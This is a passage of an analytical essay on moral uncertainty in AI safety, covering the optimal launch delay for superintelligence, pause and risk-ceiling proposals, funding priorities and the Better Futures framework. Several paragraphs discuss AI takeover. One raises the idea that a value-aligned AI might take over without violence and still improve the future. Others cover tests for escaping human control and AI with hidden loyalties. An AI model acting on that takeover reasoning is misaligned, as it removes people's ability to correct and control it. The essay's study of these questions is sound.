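Diminishing returns depend on how much money a cause receives from all donors. If AI safety already gets $1 billion a year and Karnofsky's guess about returns is right, the last dollar of an extra $100 million does only about 6% less good than the first. Diminishing returns therefore give a donor of that size little reason to split its budget. Karnofsky didn't recommend diversifying to someone giving $100,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors can sensibly focus on one area.

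*The train to crazy town*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that a donor can diversify society's giving by putting everything into a neglected cause. Suppose a donor with $100 million wants health to receive 60% of all money given to health and AI safety. GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026), about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety. If we count only these two sums, the donor should give the full $100 million to health, which would raise health's share to only 52%. But if we also count large health funders such as the Gates Foundation, health probably has more than 60% already, and the donor should give everything to AI safety.

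The donor therefore needs to know what the next dollar would achieve, and a cause's total funding is only a rough guide to that. Expected funding matters too. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of money depends on two stock-market listings. If that money arrives, other donors may soon pay for the best safety projects, which would favour giving to health. But Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money they receive now is worth more than the same amount in two years.

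Large funders are in a different position, because their own grants can use up a cause's best opportunities. Coefficient Giving is large in this sense, because it provides a large part of the money that goes to AI safety. It was suggested in the forum discussion that even Coefficient Giving might be small, since it directed only about 0.001% of gross world product in 2025, but almost none of that product goes to AI safety. Open Philanthropy also planned to take other donors into account. If two worldviews seemed equally appealing but 99% of philanthropy followed one of them, that would be a reason to give more to the other.

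### Choices that don't divide

Splitting works best when the budget is large enough to fund many separate projects, several views are plausible, and each cause's best opportunities run out. It works badly when a project is useless below a certain size, or when the shares would fund opposite policies. If the person-affecting share funded lobbying for faster AI and the total-view share funded lobbying for a delay, much of the spending would cancel out.

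A launch date can't be divided in this way, because everyone shares the same one. A government could delay AI by six months instead of a year, but that wouldn't set aside part of the outcome for each view, as splitting a budget does. The compromise might also be worse than either no delay or the full year. If developers need the full year to complete a crucial safety test, and AI medicine would prevent every death, a six-month delay would lead to 31 million deaths without making AI any safer.

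## Setting a pace for AI development that rival views can accept

A government can look for a launch date, or a rule for choosing one, that people with different moral views could accept, since it can't set a separate date for each view. To do that, it needs to know how long a wait is best according to each view, and how much worse an earlier or later launch would be by that view's standards.

### The best delay for people alive today

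The 97% limit in Bostrom's simplest model comes from a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens expected lives when

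(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If AI medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Even if launching now is better than never launching, launching in five years might be better still. Bostrom's next model therefore lets the risk fall over time. Safety work lowers it at a rate r, while people die at a rate m₀ of 1 in 40 a year. A successful launch cuts the death rate to m₁, or 1 in 1,400. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

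(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

because after that, more people would die during any further delay than the extra safety would save. If the risk is already below this level, there is no reason to wait.

Suppose launching now would carry a 50% chance of killing everyone. If safety work cuts that risk by only 1% a year, people alive today do best by launching at once, since many would die before the risk changed much. At 5% or 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years, though in the 5% case the launch would still carry a 32% chance of killing everyone. At 50% a year, the best wait falls to about four years, because the work soon removes most of the risk.

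Bostrom then adjusts the model to better reflect how people value their own futures. Discounting the future by 3% a year makes the distant centuries of a long life count for little, which favours waiting. A better quality of life after the launch favours launching sooner. People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. To reflect this, Bostrom raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74. The table applies his formulas to a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, adding one assumption at a time.

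| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 97% | 9 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 44% | 15 years |
| Adding a life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6 years |
| Adding diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 9 years |

The model simplifies by assuming a constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year, which overstates the deaths during a delay of a year or two by a factor of about three. At that rate, about 200 million of the people alive today would die in the first year, while the actual number is 62 million. Most people have a low risk of dying this year and a higher one later, so an average of 40 remaining years doesn't mean that one person in 40 dies each year. The distortion is smaller over several decades.

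### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. He describes his approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the most advanced system quickly and then slow down. Until that system exists, safety researchers have to study weaker ones. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to speed up their own work. He expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years. He finds that the best pause often lasts a few months or a few years, and that in some cases people alive today would gain if the system were built sooner.

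Suppose the risk is 10% when the system first exists, and safety work cuts it to 3.7% in six months, to 2.2% over the following year, and then by about a tenth of what remains each year. At the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year, an 18-month pause is best for people alive today. At Bostrom's rate of 1 in 40 a year, a six-month pause is best for them.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a reason to doubt the first half of Bostrom's slogan. The paper models the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Following the judgements of the AI Futures Project, it puts the risk of catastrophe over that period at 75% if nobody slows down. A 12-month pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, cuts this to 15%. No later start does better, even if safety research becomes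 three times as productive by the end. Waiting until month nine is better only if half of the early safety knowledge also stops being useful as systems advance, and even then the risk is 27% instead of 30%. Stronger systems will probably make safety research easier, and the model suggests that this doesn't by itself justify hurrying towards them.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

Häggström objects that the model counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He doubts that an average person would answer 95%, or even 1%, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. Most would find the question absurd. Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for others who are already alive. He suggests that old people's concern for their grandchildren roughly cancels out young people's concern for their parents.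 This calculation leaves out a living person's wish that humanity should continue after them, although that is a preference of someone who exists.

Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent to a launch. He doesn't ask for unanimity because that would amount to a ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports polling in which 64% of people in the United States think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, which suggests that an early launch wouldn't get majority consent there.

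The model's treatment of risk is also a problem. Bostrom notes that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Hardly anyone would accept the second bargain, and the first is worse for someone who cares about humanity's survival, because the 3% left alive in the second could rebuild. Bostrom has replied to critics that the model shows only when life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable.

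Häggström finds such disclaimers unsatisfactory because he thinks they let Bostrom disown the policy while readers in power take it literally. Bostrom has since said that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it may be one caucus in a moral parliament. The model can be used in that way, to work out what one group of delegates should ask for, but the other delegates need their own figure.

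### The best delay for the whole future

If nearly all the value at stake lies in future generations, the deaths during a delay matter much less than the chance that something else destroys civilisation before the launch. For this case, Bostrom cites Damon Binder's rule of waiting until another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by no more than the yearly background risk of catastrophe.

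The rule for existing people is the same, except that their death rate replaces the background risk. If c is the yearly loss from waiting and we ignore the other terms, the best time to launch under either view is when the remaining risk falls to c / (c + r). The table assumes a starting risk of 10%, a death rate of 0.75% a year and a background risk of 0.1% a year.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay for existing people | Risk at launch | Best delay for the whole future | Risk at launch |
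|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 years | 10% | 33 years | 2% |
| 10% | 4 years | 7% | 23 years | 1% |
| 30% | 5 years | 2.4% | 11 years | 0.3% |

The one-year delay resembles the first row, since cutting a 10% risk by half a percentage point removes 5% of it. At that rate, the dates preferred under the two views are 33 years apart, compared with less than seven years at 30% a year. Faster safety research therefore reduces the disagreement as well as the danger, and a funder can bring the preferred dates closer together without changing anyone's population ethics.

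The whole-future view doesn't favour waiting indefinitely. If weaker AI systems made the world more dangerous and raised the background risk to 0.5% a year, the best delay under this view in the middle row would fall from 23 years to about seven. The long delays in the table also depend on safety research keeping the same pace for decades, which isn't guaranteed.

Existing people don't all want the same thing either. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving priority to the worse off favours speed. In the middle row, someone with a 5% chance of dying each year should want to launch at once. A 20-year-old would do best to wait about 27 years if her annual risk of death stayed at 0.07%, and somewhat less given that the risk rises with age. Her self-interest alone therefore favours a launch date closer to the whole-future view's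 than to the one that suits her grandparents.

Häggström's point about preferences narrows the gap further. Living people may value humanity's survival for its own sake, even if they would die before the launch. If they give it more than about 35% of the weight they give their own chance of an extended life, some delay becomes worthwhile for them in the 5% row.

### A date between the two

Missing the best date by a few years loses little value on either view, but missing it by decades can lose a lot. The next table shows this for the case where risk falls by 10% a year.

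| Launch after | Share of people alive today who reach a successful launch, on average | Chance that humanity reaches a successful launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 4 years | 90.5% | 92.9% |
| 10 years | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| 23 years | 83.3% | 96.7% |

On the whole-future view, moving the launch from four years to ten achieves almost two thirds of the gain from waiting 23 years. Existing people bear about a sixth of the loss they would suffer from the longer wait, which is still about 97 million lives in expectation. But waiting the remaining 13 years would lose another 500 million of their lives and add only 1.4 percentage points to humanity's chances.

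Maximising expected choiceworthiness with a shared unit would give a date near 23 years, because the stakes on the whole-future view are so large. Bargaining would usually give a date between the two views' best dates. Both methods require a forecast of how fast safety research will progress, and if the forecast is wrong, the resulting date could be bad on both views.

### Pauses that end when tests are good enough

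A government could instead agree on the evidence it needs before a launch. Bostrom models this with a system whose initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and its chance of failing equals the risk at that moment. The average risk starts at 50% and has fallen to 40% by the first test. Passing that test lowers the average to 24%, while failing raises it to 64%. The best policy is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, which a fixed date would not allow.

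This reduces the moral dispute to how much risk is acceptable at launch. When risk falls by 10% a year, the acceptable level is 7% for existing people and 1% on the whole-future view. The two sides could settle on 3% without predicting how fast risk will fall. The pause would then last about 12 years if risk fell by 10% a year, but only four if it fell by 30%.

But tests like these can't measure such low risks. A system with a 3% risk passes 97% of the time, and one with a 7% risk passes 93% of the time. Twenty straight passes would be only about 2.3 times as likely from the safer system. Any agreed standard would therefore also depend on other evidence, such as whether researchers understand why the system behaves safely. Whoever judged that evidence would have a large say over the launch date. The tests are also useless if decision-makers intend to launch regardless of the result.

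### Risk ceilings with deadlines

A pause that depends on tests might never end, so presentists could reasonably reject it. One remedy is to promise a limit on the delay as well as the risk. Gan works out when a regulator can keep both promises. The deadline in the paper represents the year or so a rival would need to catch up, but it would also limit how many people die during the pause.

In Gan's scenario, hazard is capped at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and development may finish at most 12 months late. Without safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a company uses all its computing power, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

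The policy Gan studies most closely spends the first year entirely on safety, then follows the original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples during that year, the company can repeat its research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Gan doesn't settle whether another policy could work if safety research is between 57% and 69% as productive as assumed. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements and the paper's own assumptions, since nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

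Keeping both promises is hardest when safety research is slow, which is also when the moral views disagree most. A law that contains both should therefore specify which one takes priority. Otherwise, whoever holds office at the deadline will decide whether to exceed the ceiling.

A monthly ceiling can also allow more total risk than it seems to. If each of three companies may impose a 1% risk every month, the total over a year can reach about 30%, three times the starting risk in the table of delays. Gan calculates that the ceiling in the scenario would allow a 77% risk over 30 months, although the simulated policies stay far below that. A limit on total risk over the whole period would be closer to what matters on both views.

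### Slower general systems and faster medicine

If medicine lowered the death rate during a delay, the best delay for people alive today would be longer. Suppose specialised AI helped cut the death rate from 0.75% to 0.375% a year. The best delays for existing people would rise from zero to about seven years, from four to about ten, and from five to about seven. When risk falls by 30% a year, their best date would then be only about four years earlier than the whole-future date.

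In a more extreme example from Bostrom, if we became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. People would then face the same risk of death over those 50 years as they now face in less than ten. Confidence that the treatments were coming could be reason enough to wait, because people could already expect to live longer without superintelligence.

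This is the most attractive compromise in principle, because it reduces the harm from waiting instead of asking one side to accept it, but it may be hard to carry out. Bostrom expects clinical trials and worldwide distribution to take years, so death rates are unlikely to fall quickly. And if medical AI depends on the general systems that a government is slowing down, a policy of faster medicine could become an excuse to speed up AI development in general.

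### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that even a well-planned pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Work could move to less careful companies or countries, or an exemption for national security could push it into military projects with less public oversight. Regulators could require paperwork that does nothing to reduce the real danger. And if chips and algorithms keep improving while development of the most advanced systems is paused, progress could be explosive once the pause ends.

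He considers it relatively safe for a leading company to use its lead to pause, since this needs no new authority and the pause ends when a competitor catches up, though that may be too soon. A government ban can last longer but is more likely to remain in place after it is no longer needed, and a tightly enforced international ban leaves nowhere for development to continue.

Both moral views give reason to worry that a temporary pause will become permanent. On Bostrom's simplest figures, people alive today would lose 1,360 of 1,400 expected years of life if nobody ever launched advanced AI. For them, a 1% chance of that outcome is worse than the deaths during a one-year pause. If a permanent ban also deprived humanity of most of its future, the same 1% chance would be as bad on the whole-future view as ten years of background risk. A pause that expires unless a legislature renews it in light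 of new evidence is therefore better on both views than one that continues until someone repeals it.

### What companies and governments proposed in 2026

In August 2026, frontier AI development seemed to have slowed without any formal agreement. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, describes a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body to test them. Checks before release come at the late stage that Bostrom favours, but they don't stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

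OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to work on safety, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Anthropic is delaying model training for at least six weeks, until January at the earliest, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to working on safety and security, more than 100 others are following, and smaller research projects continue.

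Moving those engineers may matter more than the six weeks. In Gan's scenario, a pause produces safety knowledge at half the usual rate if all computing power goes to customers, but at more than twice the usual rate if the freed research computers go to safety work.

Amodei also proposed legal limits. The fuller Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, describes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its successors. Regulators could extend this period considerably. For the first 14 days after training any model, the company also couldn't use it for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside companies, and he would rather ban models above certain capability levels until they have adequate safeguards than limit computing power directly. OpenAI proposed an adjustable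 ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each increase.

| Proposal | When development may go ahead | Limit on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's postponed training | When Anthropic is satisfied with its safety progress | None |
| Amodei's waiting period | After 60 to 90 days | Regulators can extend it |
| OpenAI's adjustable ceiling | When a company proves its safeguards for the next level | None stated |
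| AI Futures Project's risk cap | While assessors put a company's risk below, for example, 1% a month | None in the cap itself |
| Gan's joint promise | While the monthly hazard stays below the ceiling | 12 months |

Amodei's waiting period is the closest of these to slowing general systems without slowing medicine. As UA.News describes it, the rule restricts using a new model to build better ones, so scientists could presumably still use the new model to look for treatments. If the rule did delay AI medicine by 90 days, and that medicine would have prevented every death, about 15 million people would die because of the delay. The wait would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.19 percentage points to save that many people alive today. On the whole-future view, a cut of 0.025 points would be enough. The delays would add up if the rule applied to every new generation of models, so the case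 for each delay depends on what researchers learn during it.

OpenAI's ceiling is closer to a pause that ends once test results are good. It would satisfy the whole-future view if the safeguards were strict, but it gives presentists no assurance about timing. UA.News notes that OpenAI hasn't said what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei would give regulators the power to block dangerous models, but he would let them decide which companies the rules cover.

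Critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that protect it from competitors. A slowdown would also save the leading companies some of the high cost of training new models. Self-interest doesn't make the rules bad, but it is another reason for someone other than the companies to write and enforce them. A private agreement between competitors might also be an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

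A national law could still fail if a rival country raced ahead. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are closely matched and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. If they think losing control of AI would be bad enough, each pauses even when the other doesn't. Between these cases, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other tries to overtake it.

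The outcome depends on how bad each state thinks catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, which is partly a moral judgement. On Bostrom's simplest figures, each living person gains 1,360 years of life from success and loses 40 from failure, so the loss is about 3% of the gain. A government that counted future generations could put the loss at many times the gain. Two governments that agreed about the 15% risk could therefore disagree about whether to pause.

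## Choosing AI safety work that several views support

Governments that can't agree on a pause can still fund AI safety work, and so can donors. People with very different moral views support this work. But "AI safety" covers projects that work in different ways, and a project that helps according to one view can do harm according to another.

### Eight kinds of work and four moral views

The table shows whether each kind of work does good, ignoring financial cost. "Probably" means that the work seems good on balance despite some objection to it. The person-affecting view is the narrow version, and the rights-based view is the deontological one that objects to exposing people to new dangers without their consent.

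| Work | Person-affecting | Total | Suffering-focused | Rights-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| International verification | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Preventing AI-enabled seizures of power | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
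| Work against extreme suffering | Neutral | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Welfare of AI systems | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Long moratorium | No | Probably | Probably | Unclear |

On the total view, the value of alignment research depends on whether an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, and Barnett doubts that it would be. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) distinguishes value-alignment, where an AI wants to do good, from corrigibility, where it lets people correct it. An AI with fairly good values might take over without violence, leave people a flourishing society on Earth and use the resources of other solar systems for something worthwhile. Value-alignment can therefore improve the future on the total view even if people lose control. But it may make an AI harder to correct, and *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* warns that an AI with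 slightly wrong values could do great harm. Such near misses also worry people with suffering-focused views, and Gloor strongly favours alignment work only if researchers take care to avoid the worst ones.

Testing can show that an AI system can escape human control or help someone design a pathogen. On a suffering-focused view, tests for escape are useful because a misaligned AI might create vast suffering. Tests for pathogen design are less clearly good, because they mostly prevent catastrophes that would not be followed by an AI civilisation, and on this view human survival may be worse than such a catastrophe.

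Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who steals them can run it. Good security keeps the weights away from careless or cruel people, and lets a leading country slow down without losing its lead. But the leader might then keep its power permanently. A lasting autocracy is a concern on the total view because it could waste much of the future, and on a suffering-focused view because it could put a sadist in charge. Forethought recommends security that limits even senior executives' access, which protects against lasting autocracy as well as theft.

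International verification means checking that countries keep their agreements about AI, for example by tracking chips or researchers. It makes joint slowdowns possible and arms races less likely. A presentist should support it if it enforces a short, useful pause, but not if it enforces a pause that causes more deaths than it prevents. From a rights-based perspective, tracking chips is easier to justify than tracking people.

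Work to prevent seizures of power addresses AI systems that are loyal to one leader, hide their loyalties or give a small group exclusive access to new weapons. Forethought suggests requiring AIs to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and buying military AI from several suppliers. One commenter on a LessWrong post, *How to make the future better*, worries that philosophical progress might go wrong more easily in a decentralised, competitive world. That would matter on the total view, but a dictator seems no more likely to make such progress. On a suffering-focused view, spreading power also leaves more rivals who could threaten one another. Some methods are also risky on every view. For example, speeding up AI in democracies could fuel an arms race.

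Research on preventing extreme suffering aims to stop future AIs from creating suffering minds or carrying out cruel threats. Most of the possible victims don't exist yet, so the research is close to neutral on the narrow person-affecting view.

Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, so on the total view, early decisions about how to treat AI systems could matter enormously. Protecting AIs from suffering or paying them for their work could also reduce their incentive to take over. But if AIs could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters, and granting them rights too early could increase the risk of humans losing control. A presentist must weigh that risk against the reduced incentive for takeover, and decide whether any AI running today counts as a person. For a deontologist, the question is how much protection to give a being that might have no rights at all.

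### Counting the cost

If probable support is enough, alignment research, testing, weight security and work against seizures of power all pass the test of direction. Work against extreme suffering fails because presentism is neutral about it, but no view opposes it, so a presentist who helps to fund it loses only the money.

Suppose each project costs $1 billion. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, a project that reduces extinction risk is worth its cost to Americans alive today if it cuts the risk by at least 1 in 4.8 million. A seizure of power might kill nobody, but if it made living people's remaining years a tenth less valuable, a project to prevent it would need to cut its chance by about 1 in 480,000. For a donor who could instead save lives for $5,000 each, a project would need to cut extinction risk by 1 in 41,000 to do as much good. Nobody has measured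 whether such projects achieve any of these reductions.

Rival views may no longer all support alignment research once we count its cost. On a suffering-focused view, $1 billion could easily do more good elsewhere if researchers pay little attention to near misses. Research designed to avoid near misses is more likely to be worth its cost on all of these views.

Testing can lose the support of some views if it takes too long. If a medicine would prevent every death, 170,000 people would die for each day it was delayed. On the person-affecting view, a day of testing would therefore have to cut extinction risk by at least 1 in 48,000, and a month of testing by about 0.06 percentage points. Weight security has an advantage over testing because a company can protect a system without delaying its release. It comes closest to passing the test of worth, provided that it also restricts the company's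 own leaders.

### Better Futures and the total view's ranking

The views are even less likely to agree on what should come first, because people who hold the total view disagree about this among themselves. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the future we get if we survive may matter at least as much as survival.

The argument rests on a simple model, which Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out:

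expected value of the future ≈ S × F

Surviving (S) is the probability that we get through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future with almost no value, such as extinction or a takeover by AIs that create nothing worthwhile. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we avoid such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best future we could feasibly achieve.

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe (S) and an expected value for surviving futures of 10% of the best future's value (F). Both figures are close to his own views. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise S to 100% and add 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as eliminating the risk.

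F could be low even if life became wonderful by today's standards. People might end poverty and disease but mistreat digital minds, or waste the resources beyond our solar system. On views where value grows in proportion to resources, a future is close to the best possible only if people devote almost all resources to some very specific use. On some views that put a ceiling on value, even a small amount of suffering makes a future fall far short of the best. MacAskill once estimated F at below 1%. He raised this to nearly 10% after considering how people might converge on good values or trade with one another, and now puts it at 5% to 10%.

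The ratio between the two problems is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), so it depends heavily on the estimates of S and F. The first four rows use Forethought's figures.

| Chance of surviving | Value of the future if we survive | Scale of the flourishing problem relative to survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.26 |

The last row represents someone who doubts the two problems are separate. In the discussion *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, one commenter expects that solving alignment would probably bring near-optimal flourishing and that failing would kill everyone. Survival is then almost four times as large a problem as flourishing.

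The ratio could also be higher than the model suggests, because a world that needs saving is probably doing badly in other ways. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one, so the saved future is worth on average only 1.9% of the best future. With these figures, the ratio rises from 36 to about 185.

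A problem's priority depends on more than its size. Forethought estimates that flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplied together, these estimates favour work on flourishing by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Forethought claims only that the two are at least comparable, because the tractability estimate is the least certain. Most people want to survive, so clearer signs of danger could bring far more money to work on survival. Few people care how a distant civilisation divides up the stars. Work on such questions often needs international rules, and it may not produce results before superintelligence arrives.

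*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that MacAskill understates his case for work on flourishing. If the value of the future is the product of hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth a tiny fraction of the best one, and work on flourishing could be far more important even if it is extremely intractable. The post also raises two objections. First, nobody knows what the world will look like after an intelligence explosion, so the effects of work on flourishing are hard to predict. For example, a space treaty signed today might be worse than one written later with the help of superintelligence. Second, a product of factors that are all above zero can never be negative, so the model leaves out futures with negative value, such as those in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife or mistreats digital minds on a vast scale.

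Forethought's model assumes that F is positive. If F were negative, raising the chance of survival would do harm, but making the future better would still do good. In principle, then, flourishing is a more robust goal than survival, though it is hard to find a project that reliably promotes it.

These arguments have little force on the narrow person-affecting view, and MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people alive today generally favour survival. Even someone who counts future people might find the gap less important than the percentages make it look. A participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best needn't be barren. Our own world with all harm and pain removed might have only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future.

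On MacAskill's figures, the safety programme's 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk adds 0.01% of the best future's value. Raising F from 10% to 10.0125% would add the same amount. Someone who accepts these figures could therefore rank work on value-alignment, preventing autocracy or the rights of digital minds above testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Why the views rarely agree on rank

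A donor with a suffering-focused view would probably prioritize work to prevent extreme suffering. MacAskill estimates that, under moral uncertainty, suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. He still suspects, though he is far from certain, that making good futures better is a higher priority than preventing vast suffering. A presentist donor might prefer bed nets to all eight kinds of work. On a rights-based view, AI developers must first test and secure their own systems, but a donor who didn't create the danger may support something else.

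Combining the views doesn't settle the order either. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one:

| Option | Near-best future | Ordinary utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

They split credence equally among three versions of utilitarianism. One puts no limit on how good or bad a future can be, another limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be. If we match the views on the gap between extinction and the best future, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction, because dystopia is so terrible on the view that limits only the good. If we equalise the views' variance, the two options are almost equal, with the cautious one slightly ahead. If we match each pair of views where they seem to agree, the ambitious option is much better. How far to focus on safety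 can therefore depend on how we combine the views, even when all of them are utilitarian.

### A moratorium as a general remedy

Advocates of a global moratorium on superintelligence argue that it would help with every unsolved problem at once. Even if researchers solve alignment, AI could lead to coups, permanent mass unemployment, conflict between AIs or the mistreatment of digital minds. If any of these problems could ruin the future, solving only one achieves little.

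Suppose there are six such problems, each with an independent 80% chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving all six is about 26%. Guaranteeing a solution to one of them raises that chance to 33%, while a moratorium that raises the chance for each problem to 90% raises it to 53%. Forethought makes a similar argument for slowing an intelligence explosion, which could delay many pivotal decisions and give institutions more time to react.

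Advocates of a moratorium argue against leaving the remaining problems to an aligned superintelligence. They say that developers who give the system fixed values have to answer the moral questions beforehand, and that if it instead obeys people, whoever gets access first could use it to seize power. Solving alignment therefore doesn't guarantee that people will get time to reflect.

A presentist still has reason to object to a ten-year moratorium. If AI medicine would have prevented every death, 620 million people would die because of the moratorium, and it would have to cut extinction risk by about 7.6 percentage points to save as many living people. Better treatment of digital minds and wiser use of distant galaxies hardly change this calculation, because nearly all the benefits go to beings who don't exist yet. Preventing tyranny or mass unemployment would help people alive today, but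 much less than preventing their deaths.

On the total view, a moratorium on AI development is valuable only if it eventually ends, since a permanent one could lose most of the future's potential value. On a suffering-focused view, it gives researchers time to avoid the worst failures and postpones space settlement, which could spread suffering, but an unrelated catastrophe in the meantime could leave a crueller society to develop AI. On a rights-based view, it protects people from a risk they haven't consented to, but it also stops willing developers from working and keeps patients from possible cures.

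The powers needed to enforce the moratorium could make a seizure of power more likely. Suppose the moratorium raises the chance of solving each of the other five problems to 90%. If it also lowers the chance of avoiding a seizure from 80% to below about 44%, people are less likely to solve all six problems than they would be without the moratorium.

A country might also break the agreement to overtake its rivals, and rules can't easily stop people from improving software. Forethought sees some reason for optimism, because few political leaders would want an economy that doubled every six months and threatened their own position. Rivals would probably notice cheating and could speed up in response.

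Supporters of a pause disagree about when to start. Some would wait a couple of years, until AI can do more of the research, because they think a pause would then be several times as useful. Others reply that AI may remain worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at mathematics or coding, so it might not help with the work that matters. An early pause could also help build the institutions for a later one. Whenever a pause happens, the extra time helps only with problems that people are working on.

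### Broad projects and specialised portfolios

If work must be acceptable on every view, any single view can rule it out. A person with 0.1% credence in a view on which extinction is good could not support anything that prevents it. Work that is acceptable on every view may also be far from the best on any of them.

Suppose a foundation has $90 million and gives equal credence to the person-affecting, total and suffering-focused views. It can fund broad testing that is as cost-effective as the safety programme, or three specialised projects. The table shows what $1 million achieves. The figures for the total and suffering-focused views are invented points, which can't be compared across columns.

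| Project | Person-affecting (lives saved) | Total (points) | Suffering-focused (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad testing | 82 | 10 | 2 |
| Health charities | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules for space resources | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Work against extreme suffering | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Testing is the only project that does good on all three views. Even so, the foundation can do better on every view without it.

| Spending | Person-affecting | Total | Suffering-focused |
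|---|---|---|---|
| $90m on testing | 7,380 | 900 | 180 |
| $30m on each specialised project | 6,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| $40m on health, $25m on each of the others | 8,000 | 1,250 | 1,000 |

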